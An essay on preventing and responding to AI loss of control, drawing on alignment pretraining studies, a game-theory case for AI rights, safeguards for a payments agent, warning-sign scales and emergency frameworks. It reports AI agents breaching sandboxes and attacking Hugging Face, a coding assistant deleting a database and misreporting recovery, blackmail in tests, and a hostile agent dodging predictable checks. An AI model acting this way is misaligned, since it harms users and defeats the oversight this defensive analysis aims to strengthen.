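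Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four small language models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that differed only in what their training text said about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9 percent of the documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents, such as news stories, research papers and science fiction, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs did the wrong thing in one model's documents and the right thing in the other's, where the text also explained why they had rejected the alternative.

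The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. The bad action always had some appeal for an AI, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, an AI designing its own successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left out the situations in the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread beyond what the documents covered.

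This table shows how often each model chose the bad action:

| Training text | Questions like the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the model choose better, so such text clearly affects its choices. But adding millions of stories about bad AI had only a small effect that didn't carry over to other questions, while stories about good AI had a far larger effect that did.

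After pretraining, companies train models further to be helpful and safe before releasing them. When Tice and colleagues did this to all four models and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 percent of the time and the one trained on the good stories 9 percent. The model trained on extra bad stories also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But some other versions, trained on the bad stories only near the end of pretraining, remained worse.

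The improvement from further training may not last. According to the team's Alignment Forum post, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, later training on harmless material moved the models back towards their earlier behaviour. Models that had been trained mostly on text about bad AI got worse, and those that had been trained only on text about good AI got better.

These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and they couldn't use tools or carry out a plan. A model may pick the good answer because it has learned what a good AI is supposed to say. The team trained only one model of each kind because each run used about 20,000 hours of advanced chip time, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

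Companies with much larger models have followed up the idea. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies how far such documents shape behaviour beyond the situations they describe. Anthropic blames stories about evil AI for its models' blackmail in staged tests. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that fiction about admirable AIs, and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, improved the model's conduct in tests that looked nothing like those texts. Training on prompts that closely resembled the blackmail test cut blackmail but didn't improve conduct elsewhere.

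Others think the effect is minor. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls pretraining "a minority influence over the overall alignment of the model" and thinks later training matters much more. The July break-ins fit that view, because the cheating behind them grew over training runs in which OpenAI rewarded agents for finishing tasks.

None of this is a good reason to stop writing about the danger. The good stories in the experiment often described an AI that considered a harmful act and rejected it, so they discussed the danger too. Adding them worked much better than the filter did, and lowered the models' average scores on seven tests of ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points. It is also easier than persuading novelists to stop writing about killer robots, since adding the stories during the last 1 percent of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

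### Why reassurance might not be enough

Better stories may make an AI less inclined to fight, but they don't change what it would gain by fighting. In Goldstein's game each side would hold back if it trusted the other, so reassurance could be enough. Salib and Goldstein think that people and capable misaligned AI systems would be in a worse position. They use these payoffs:

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
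|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Trust doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because even a side that was certain the other meant well would do best by attacking.

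Salib and Goldstein base these payoffs on current law. An AI is its owner's property, and the owner gains by replacing a system that shares 40 percent of the owner's goals with one that shares 80 percent. The police and courts would take the owner's side. The AI has no legal way to pursue its own goals, so it loses everything if its owner replaces it. Each side would also want its attack to be final, because an opponent that recovered could hit back.

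They concede that other payoffs are possible and choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case. They also assume that surprise gives the attacker a large advantage. If a lone attacker got 2,900 instead of 5,000, trust would again be enough.

Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. In their example, people then make the AI work for them, and it gets 1,500 while they get 3,500. The AI obeys because rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But this peace is fragile. If a lone attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. Giving it the 1,000 it could get by rebelling leaves them 2,999, so they would do better to leave it alone, and then it would attack. Such a right is also hard to believe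 in, because people lose whatever it gives the AI.

### What contracts would change

Their preferred remedy relies on ordinary trade. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6 and the seller at 1. If they trade at a price of 3, each ends up with 3. Without courts, either could cheat and get 5, so neither trusts the other and each is left with 1. Contract law makes the cheat pay damages and costs, which cuts the reward for cheating from 5 to 2, so both keep the deal.

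A contract not to go to war wouldn't work, because nobody could sue after losing the war. Courts could enforce small bargains, though, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. If both sides gain 3 from each trade, each will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, which is more than a successful surprise attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, as companies can. AI systems would also need the right to own property, so that people couldn't take their earnings, and the right to sue over deliberate harm, so that people couldn't bargain by threatening to destroy them.

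The Portuguese Inquisition illustrates the problem. It confiscated its victims' wealth, much of it from merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants couldn't collect debts from partners it had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to trade with Portugal.

With these rights, the game changes:

| | People trade | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI trades** | More than 5,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
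| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

Peace is now each side's best choice, but only if it expects the other to choose peace too, so peace again depends on trust. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, each has to be 99.9 percent sure that the other will choose peace. If trade is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 trades, 50 percent is enough, and at 14,000, 10 percent is enough. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than a takeover to make peace secure.

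Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of their model and say that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. That is wrong if the gain from each trade is fixed. If a side values each trade at 99 percent of the one before, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 300 today. For the series to be worth 5,000, the side would have to value each trade at 99.94 percent of the one before. Larger gains would solve the problem, since at 99 percent, trades worth 60 each would total 6,000. But the argument then depends on how much AI and people would have to offer each other.

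The evidence cited that trade keeps the peace comes from people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have seen less violence between them. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings may not apply to AIs, which could copy themselves and might expect to be ten times stronger in a few years.

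### What rights could make worse

Rights would let an AI earn money, which it could spend on computers, weapons or political influence. Rights meant to keep the peace could therefore speed up the shift in power that makes war more likely. Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve or copy themselves without human oversight, and would have no general right to privacy. They might have to keep records of how they use computing power. An AI with property has something to lose, so fines would begin to deter it. The fines would have to reflect how much an offence helped the AI escape control, because the offence might cause no immediate harm.

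They also argue that, at worst, granting AI systems rights would delay a war that would otherwise come at once. This argument relies heavily on their assumption that war is almost certain without rights. Suppose people would win half of all wars against today's AI but none against a much stronger one, and that rights prevent any early war. If war without rights is certain, people lose half the time, so rights are worth granting as long as the chance of a later war is below 50 percent. But if the chance of war without rights is only 10 percent, people lose 5 percent of the time, and rights are worth granting only if the chance of a later war is below 5 percent. Someone who doubts that AI systems are bound to fight therefore has much less reason to support granting them rights.

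An AI might not trust its rights to last either. Salib and Goldstein want people to grant them early, while AI is still weak enough to dominate, because making a concession that nobody can force is a sign of sincerity. But they answer the worry that people could never take the rights back by saying that people would probably unite and override those rights after a frightening incident. An AI that understood this would see that it could lose its rights just when it needed them, perhaps because of something another AI had done.

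Salib and Goldstein argue that a much stronger AI could still gain by hiring humans, even if it didn't need to trade with them. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300. In the same way, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, because any chips it used to run repair robots couldn't be used to find primes.

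This works only if what the AI lacks is something people don't need. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. If the AI lacked energy, it would do better to take the power stations and let people starve.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest making war more damaging to an AI, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. The threat might deter an AI that cared about chips. But the system might go off by mistake, and it could provoke an attack by an AI that wanted to disable it before anyone used it.

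### Smaller promises

Companies can offer AI systems some reassurance without any change in the law. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

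Saklakov's model suggests how much such a promise would have to be worth to an AI. In the model, shutdown is worth nothing to the agent. For the agent with a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, a takeover is worth 69 and cooperating 50.3, so shutdown would have to be worth about 38 steps of reward for it to cooperate. Stored weights do nothing, so an agent that wants to get things done in the world would value storage only if it expected somebody to run it again. An agent that cares mainly about not being erased might value storage a great deal. Either way, the promise costs the company very little and doesn't make the AI any stronger.

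In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris go further and propose that companies pay a misaligned AI to reveal its goals or to work honestly on safety. An early model might well accept, because developers will probably replace it with a model that has different goals before it is strong enough to win a fight. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance of taking over, it would do better to accept a firm promise of 2 percent of what it would gain from a takeover. The deal would also give people evidence about AI motives that they can't get by waiting.

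Such a deal depends on the AI believing the company, and companies often lie to their models. For example, researchers stage tests in which an executive is about to shut a model down, because they need to find out how models behave. In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden suggests that a company could reserve a special phrase for statements it guarantees to be true, teach its models what the phrase means, and never use it in a deceptive test. Tests could then continue without giving models reason to doubt every promise. But a single broken promise would destroy trust in the phrase, and a model can't easily check whether the company has kept its word. Later models would learn about the company's record, as they do about hostile robots, from the text they train on.

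## Choose precautions that work whatever the AI's motives

A promise to an AI is useful only if the people making it have correctly guessed what the AI wants. Military planners have a similar problem when they don't know who will attack them or why. They can prepare for one enemy's expected plan, or for the kinds of attack that many enemies could make.

Defences against a specific enemy are easier to budget for and explain. A government that expects its neighbour to invade along a particular road can estimate how many tanks will come and buy enough weapons to stop them. But those weapons may be of little use if the enemy does something else. In the 1930s France fortified its border with Germany and planned to fight the main battle in Belgium. In May 1940 most of Germany's tanks came through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that French commanders thought an army would take too long to cross, and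 France signed an armistice about six weeks later.

The alternative is capability-based planning, which means preparing for what an actor could do without first settling what it intends. The RAND Corporation analyst Paul Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), explained how the US Department of Defense could do this. Davis lists possible conflicts, from a North Korean invasion of South Korea to raids on drug lords, and looks for demanding tasks that many of them share, such as halting an invading army quickly. An army that meets little resistance can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so to stop any such invader within 100 kilometres, the whole defence has to work within one to two and a half days.

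This approach can cost more, because the possible threats are endless, and a government that tries to prepare for all of them may prepare poorly. Davis therefore includes a limited budget in the definition, so that planners have to choose. The approach also fails if it becomes too vague to test. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) attributes the failings of older military planning more to relying on single scenarios than to thinking about threats. Planners should still test a general plan against several particular enemies.

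### Why this suits AI

An AI's intent is hard to estimate, and even a good estimate can go out of date while the AI is working. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that the engineer Daniel Alabi thinks OpenAI's mistake in July was to rely on a judgment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. Alabi would reassess a long task whenever the model gains a new ability or tool.

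Different motives can also do the same damage. If a hospital's records vanish, the patients are in equal danger whether the agent misread an instruction, obeyed a criminal or meant to do harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, designed a playbook on this basis. They set aside what a system is able and inclined to do, which nobody can yet measure well, and concentrate on three things that people decide:

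- **Deployment context** is the job people give the system and the place where it works.
- **Affordances** are the tools and connections it has.
- **Permissions** are what it may do with them.

The playbook covers both misaligned goals and what Stix and colleagues call "pure malfunctions", which they think would occasionally happen even if developers had solved the alignment problem.

For example, suppose a company lets an AI agent approve payments. The company receives 1,000 invoices a week, averaging $4,000 each. The agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, and approves payment if they match.

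### List what the system could affect

Engineers who work on aircraft and chemical plants start with the outcomes they can't accept, called losses, and then look for hazards, the conditions that could lead to those losses. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three such methods to an imaginary AI developer that uses coding agents on its own software. These methods can find dangers that arise when every part works as intended but they combine badly.

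For the payments company, the losses include money going to the wrong account and suppliers going unpaid. One hazard is an agent that can both change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier, because it could send money anywhere. Neither power alone would let it send money to a stranger.

Stix and colleagues would also ask whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure or the armed forces, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. Even an agent that only approves invoices could cause problems elsewhere. If the warehouse reorders goods whenever the agent approves a payment, one mistake could lead to unwanted stock as well as a wrong payment.

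The list may show that the company doesn't need an agent. Joint guidance from five countries' security agencies, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, suggests looking at other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value. A simple program could pay every invoice that exactly matches its order, leaving the rest for an agent or a clerk.

### Limit its access and permissions

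The payments agent's connection to the bank is an affordance, and the right to release up to $10,000 through it is a permission. Stix and colleagues would ask whether the task needs each affordance, and then what else that affordance would let the agent do. The agent could use email to ask suppliers about missing paperwork, but also to send them the company's confidential prices. If the agent needs email, the company can restrict it to a few addresses.

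The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied the same principle in interim advice on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it wants organisations to run higher-risk agents in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that limits what the software inside can reach. The sandbox should block connections by default and allow only those the task requires. Each agent should have its own identity and, where possible, short-lived login details. The NCSC also warns against relying on safeguards built into the model, which may be too weak or may be bypassed. DIGIT reports that the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with tools downloaded in advance, the most robust choice for particularly risky work.

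Gulf News points out that an agent can be allowed to review invoices without being allowed to release money or change bank details. The company could let its agent approve payments of up to $10,000 each and $1 million a day in total, only to accounts that a person has already verified. The company normally pays out about $800,000 each working day, so the daily cap would rarely block routine payments.

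People will come under pressure to relax these limits, sometimes from the agent itself. Stix and colleagues expect that advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access, much as an agent in AISI's test pressed a programmer to approve its code. Someone who doesn't work with the agent day to day should therefore decide whether to relax the limits. The limits also need review when the model changes. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might upgrade its agents overnight while its monitoring remains tuned to the old model.

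### Make its actions reversible

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If the payments agent has sent an instruction to the bank, Gulf News notes, the company has to find out whether the payment is still pending. It may be able to cancel a pending payment, but getting money back from a stranger's account is slow and often impossible. A delay between approval and release gives people time to cancel:

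Money beyond recall = amount approved per hour × (hours to notice and stop − hours of delay)

If people respond before the delay runs out, no money has left. Suppose that the agent begins to approve false invoices at midnight, one a minute at $4,000 each, which is $240,000 an hour. This is what the company would lose:

| Time to notice and stop | No safeguard | $1 million daily cap | One-day delay |
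|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $240,000 | $240,000 | $0 |
| 6 hours | $1.44 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 26 hours | $6.24 million | $1.48 million | $480,000 |

The company needs to know only its opponent's speed to work out how fast it has to respond, just like a defender facing an invading army.

Records need protection too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and delayed the recovery by wrongly claiming that the old ones couldn't be restored. Backups are much more useful if the agent can't access them and staff can check that they work without relying on the agent.

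Some actions, such as publishing a secret, can't be reversed, so a person has to approve them beforehand. But approval can become a formality. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation along with its work tends to confirm the explanation, however careful the reviewer is. The company could show its reviewers the invoice and delivery record first, and the agent's reasons only after they have formed an opinion.

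### Watch for warning signs

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt a method that American intelligence analysts developed in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. An indicator is a behaviour to look out for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has happened. They propose seven indicators of a possible loss of control, each of which could show up in the payments agent:

| Indicator | Meaning | Possible sign in the payments agent |
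|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while seeming to obey | It follows the rules in tests but not afterwards |
| Manipulation | Exploiting people, or working with other AI systems, to get round controls | It sends doubtful invoices to the clerk who never asks questions |
| Deception | Making people believe something false | It reports a delivery that no record shows |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | It hides errors that might lead staff to replace it |
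| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access or resources beyond its limits | It uses a manager's login |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | It approves almost everything, because quick approvals scored well |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe or reliable | Its error rate rises month after month |

Most of these signs could have an innocent explanation. The agent might have found the manager's login in a shared folder and assumed it was allowed to use it. The company can withdraw the login before anyone knows which explanation is right.

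Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different uses, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency and skill |
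| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm, or AI that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Failed controls and corrections, with harm on a large scale |

They published the scale in February 2026 and took no position on the current level. The incidents of the following months are difficult to place, because the scale combines where an incident happens with how serious the conduct is. Judged by setting, most of them are at level 1, since the agents were taking part in tests. Judged by how many indicators appeared together, several are much higher:

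| Incident | Indicators | Level by setting | Level by indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Resource acquisition, deception, goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 4 |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 3 |
| AISI's challenge | Manipulation, deception, goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 4 |
| Forms on government websites | Deception, in the false police tip | 2 | 2 |

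Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that several of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October happened during regular use, so the forms reach level 2 by setting.

Level 3 seems the fairest rating for 2026 as a whole. Similar conduct appeared at several organisations, with two or more indicators at once. It also affected outsiders who had not agreed to any test. But incidents were not widespread in ordinary use, and the UK AI Security Institute saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

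A scale based on damage gives a calmer picture. Stix and colleagues sort losses of control by how many people they harm, how badly, and how hard they are to stop. "Deviations" do limited harm and are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" losses do great damage but are still possible to contain, and "strict" losses are permanent and as bad as human extinction. Everything disclosed in 2026 so far looks like a deviation. The two ratings are compatible, because alarming behaviour may come well before serious damage, when a warning is most useful.

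A warning may also come too late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution that by level 4 such systems may already be in use on a large scale, and that they may act faster than people can respond. It helps to plan in advance how to respond to each level. The payments company could decide that if two indicators appear in the same month, the agent will only recommend payments, not make them, until somebody has investigated.

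The safeguards need monitoring as well as the agent. Carlucci and colleagues describe how they can weaken without anyone making an obvious mistake. Staff grant exceptions and forget them, they remove alarms that have never caught anything, and the agent's output grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. These changes happen under the same pressure to get work done, so several safeguards can weaken together. Managers can track this by recording the number and age of exceptions and how long people take to act on an alarm.

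### Test that it can be stopped

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt their agents immediately. An off-switch that only closes the agent's own program may not do this. Gulf News explains that an emergency control may also have to cut network access and the link to the computers that run the model. Otherwise, people could think the trouble is over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions.

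Carlucci and colleagues write that a stop command might arrive too late because the people in charge see the need for it but have to follow a slow procedure, or because the warning sits in a queue. They also compared AI developers' published safety frameworks and related documents, and found a named role with authority to extend a model's use early but none with authority to cut it back. Someone at these companies may well have that authority, but outsiders can't check.

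Eurasia Review proposes a standard for military systems that would also suit other organisations. Accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain any important action outside the AI's authority, within the time the job allows. If they can't, they have lost control of that operation, and nobody needs to prove that the machine intended to defy them. The article gives the example of a logistics system that acknowledges an order to stop while another agent working on its behalf keeps redirecting shipments.

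The payments company can test on an ordinary weekday whether it meets this standard. Staff put a harmless test payment into the queue, order the agent to stop, and time how long every connected service takes to stop. They check the bank's records rather than the agent's report. They also pay that day's urgent invoices by hand, because a manager who can't run the business without the agent will hesitate to switch it off. Before the agent restarts, a named person confirms that nothing is left over from earlier instructions.

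### If the agent is confused, hijacked or hostile

Suppose the payments agent approves $9,000 for goods that never arrived. A confused agent might have mixed up two deliveries. A hijacked agent might have obeyed a sentence that a fraudster put in the invoice, an attack known as prompt injection. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* explains that the attack works because a model receives its instructions and documents through the same channel of text, so a document can override an instruction. People have known about the problem since 2022 and still have no complete solution. A hostile agent might want the money for its own purposes, such as renting computers without its owners' knowledge.

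| Safeguard | Confused agent | Hijacked agent | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power to change bank details | Works | Works | Works |
| Cap and delay on payments | Works | Works | Works, unless the agent steals slowly |
| Records and off-switch outside its reach | Works | Works | Works, but needs the toughest testing |
| Clearer instructions | Helps a great deal | Helps a little | Doesn't help |
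| Screening of incoming documents | Helps a little | Helps, but misses some attacks | Doesn't help |
| A second model that checks approvals | Helps if it makes different mistakes | The same invoice may fool both | The two may cooperate |

A company that doesn't know which kind of agent it has should first adopt safeguards that work regardless of what the agent understands or wants.

Random checks matter more against a hostile agent. A confused agent is likely to make mistakes on invoices of every size, so checking all payments above $8,000 will find some of them. A hostile agent that learns this rule can stay below $8,000. Suppose it approves one false invoice for $4,000 each week, which neither the cap nor the delay would catch. If staff check a random 5 percent of payments and always recognise a false one, the chance of catching the agent within n false invoices is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 51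 percent after 14 weeks and 90 percent after 45, by which time it will have taken $180,000. If the agent can predict which payments staff will check, it can avoid them all, so something outside its reach has to make the selection.

People can stop the agent without knowing its motive. The motive matters most afterwards, because the company needs to know it before restarting the agent. If the agent was confused, the company can correct the instructions and start again. If it was hijacked, the company has to find the fraudster's other invoices and replace any leaked login details. If it was hostile, the company should stop using that model everywhere and recheck its past work, because copies elsewhere in the business may share its goals.

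### Protection from other people's agents

These steps apply to an organisation's own agents. The payments company may also receive invoices from agents that it can't limit or switch off, and Hugging Face was in a similar position in July. Kapoor and Narayanan, the computer scientists who doubt the value of extinction forecasts, address both situations in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay of September 2026. They propose four layers of defence:

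1. Alignment changes the AI so that it is less likely to do harm.
2. Control limits what it can do from outside, through measures such as sandboxes and monitoring.
3. Downstream defences protect the possible targets. For example, Origo mentions using AI to detect and block attacks on a company's systems.
4. Resilience means being able to recover when the other layers have failed.

Alignment and control offer little protection against people who set out to do harm with AI, because those people won't apply them. The payments company can still protect itself by phoning a supplier, on a number it already has, before accepting new bank details. Keeping a list of suppliers and debts that staff can use without the agent also makes the company more resilient.

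Kapoor and Narayanan think that extra money would achieve more if spent on control than on alignment, because companies have neglected existing control techniques. They argue that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which is important because safeguards work only if companies use them. They would now make companies liable for what their agents do.

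### Whether a clever adversary could defeat all this

Others think Kapoor and Narayanan rely too much on control. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the claim that control can reduce the risk enough without alignment. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that no available remedy is reliable yet. He thinks the Hugging Face attack developed much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for a complete takeover.

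A clever, hostile agent is much harder to stop than a confused one because it would search for a weakness that all the safeguards share. Suppose that each of four layers misses one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But if a shared weakness defeats every layer in 1 percent of attacks, about one in 100 gets through. A confused agent would find that weakness only by accident. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that one of their three methods assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the safeguards.

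The objection is strongest against monitoring, which an agent can deceive, and weaker against limits on access, which don't depend on the agent's honesty. But those limits can fail too. The NCSC warns that agents may discover flaws in their sandboxes, as OpenAI's agents did. Companies should therefore ask what a hostile expert in the agent's place could do, and pay people to try it. This is consistent with capability-based planning, which assumes neither hostility nor goodwill.

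Sometimes the worst case is too severe to risk, even if the limits would probably hold. The payments company might lose a few million dollars, which it could survive. An agent that ran a national power grid could do far more damage, so it may be better to keep agents away from its controls. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to push AI into such systems anyway, and they fear society will reach a "state of vulnerability" in which a malfunction or a misaligned goal would be enough to cause a loss of control.

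Kapoor and Narayanan say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem, and they are only cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI's abilities. If AI becomes much more capable than the people and software that restrain it, these precautions will protect us less and less. They can't replace research on alignment, but they would have stopped much of what went wrong in 2026.

### What the precautions cost if AI is harmless

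The company already needs most of these safeguards because of its human staff and suppliers, so most would be worth having even if the payments agent never misbehaved. Businesses separated the power to approve payments from the power to make them long before AI existed, because clerks make mistakes and some of them steal.

The random checks would cost about $26,000 a year if an hour of staff time costs $60. Five percent of 52,000 invoices a year is 2,600 checks, which take about 430 hours at ten minutes each. The company pays out $208 million a year. If ordinary fraud and duplicate invoices take 0.05 percent of that, it loses $104,000 a year, and the checks pay for themselves if they prevent a quarter of the loss. The one-day delay costs almost nothing, since the company can approve invoices a day earlier.

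Other safeguards make the agent less useful. If a person has to approve every payment, the company saves much less labour, and an agent without internet access can't look up a supplier's new address. Some jobs also can't wait for a delay. An agent that blocks attacks on a computer network has to act within seconds, so it needs tighter limits on what it may block. The NCSC advises organisations to keep reassessing whether the freedom they give agents suits the risk they will accept, which allows them to loosen limits that have proved unnecessary.

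Limiting which AI models companies may release could harm society far more than delaying an invoice. The essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes the drawbacks of such limits and recommends improving resilience instead. But it notes that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience.

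## Prepare for an emergency

Planning what to do if an agent gets past its limits is one of the cheaper ways to build resilience. According to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in July 2025 AI companies' published safety frameworks gave no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and governments had no common way of analysing such incidents. The researchers recommended an agreed definition of loss of control, written procedures for raising the alarm, and regular drills. They also asked governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents.

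### What a plan has to settle

Suppose ten hospitals use AI agents to order drugs and assign beds, and at two o'clock on a Sunday morning the agents begin placing orders that nobody recognises. The hospitals need to have answered five questions before that night:

1. Who detects the problem? A pharmacist may notice before any software does, and needs a number to ring. The AI company may be seeing the same thing elsewhere or, like OpenAI in July, may not yet know that its own agents are responsible.
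2. Who confirms it, and by when? Somebody has to check the orders against records that the agents can't alter. The plan also has to cover what happens if the time runs out. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, doubt leads to a pause.
3. Who may order a shutdown? A night manager might stop the agents in one hospital and an on-call director in all ten, each with a named deputy. Neither can stop the model for the AI company's other customers.
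4. How do services keep running? Staff need paper drug charts, some practice in using them, and enough stock to last until normal ordering resumes.
5. How does recovery begin? Staff save the records, find the cause, and reconnect one hospital at a time.

### Automatic brakes and deliberate escalation

The right response depends on what has gone wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental losses of control from adversarial ones. In an accident, people may have become too dependent on AI, or many systems may interact too fast for anyone to follow. In an adversarial case, an AI intentionally works to undermine human control.

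Gruetzemacher recommends guarding against accidents with circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Circuit-breakers work because the problem stops once the parts of the system can no longer set each other off. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

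An adversary adapts, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalation instead. People choose each step deliberately, at higher levels of authority as the steps become harsher, and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The framework has three classes of severity:

| Class | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: disrupts one data centre at most | Automatic off-switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
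| 1: restricts critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, controls on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a joint international response |
| 2: shuts infrastructure down | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Cutting power and industrial production, despite catastrophic harm |

Everything companies disclosed in 2026 would fit in Class 0. A Class 2 response could interrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for an imminent loss of human power over the future. The response generally shouldn't be automatic, because a false alarm would be so harmful.

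Gruetzemacher suggests moving to a higher class when the damage from the incident roughly matches the damage the response would do. This rule could make people wait too long. Suppose agents have done $10 million of damage, the total doubles every hour, and the response would cost $1 billion. Under the rule, responders would wait between six and seven hours. Without a response, the total would reach about $10 billion after ten hours. Responders can't undo past damage, so they should compare the cost of acting with the damage it would still prevent.

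Responders need to remove the AI as well as stop its activity, because a contained AI may still be present on the machines and could resume if people restore the network first. After an accident, it may be enough to switch off whatever let the systems coordinate. But an adversary might hide dormant copies and wait, so Gruetzemacher recommends that machines restart in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete.

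### When nobody can tell which kind it is

Gruetzemacher concedes that the framework doesn't explain how responders would recognise an adversary, and the attack on Hugging Face shows how hard that could be. The framework treats unplanned coordination as an accident, and nobody planned for the agents to work together. But some of them kept breaking into other systems after Hugging Face had shut them out, whereas a pure accident would have stopped when the connection broke.

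Responders who can't tell whether an AI system has malfunctioned or is acting as an adversary should disconnect it quickly and automatically, then reconnect it slowly and only after checking it. If they mistake an accident for an attack, services stay down longer than necessary, but the opposite mistake reconnects an adversary that now has the experience of a failed attempt.

This rule suits a single data centre or a group of hospitals, where a longer outage is expensive but bearable. It is much harder to apply to a power grid, where every extra hour of outage could kill people. Harsh steps might also provoke an AI that expects to be the next target, which is another reason to begin with narrow ones.

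### A rehearsal at RAND

RAND has rehearsed this kind of uncertainty with people who might have to face it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played senior American officials advising the president. Some players had held senior government posts, and others were government staff or research analysts.

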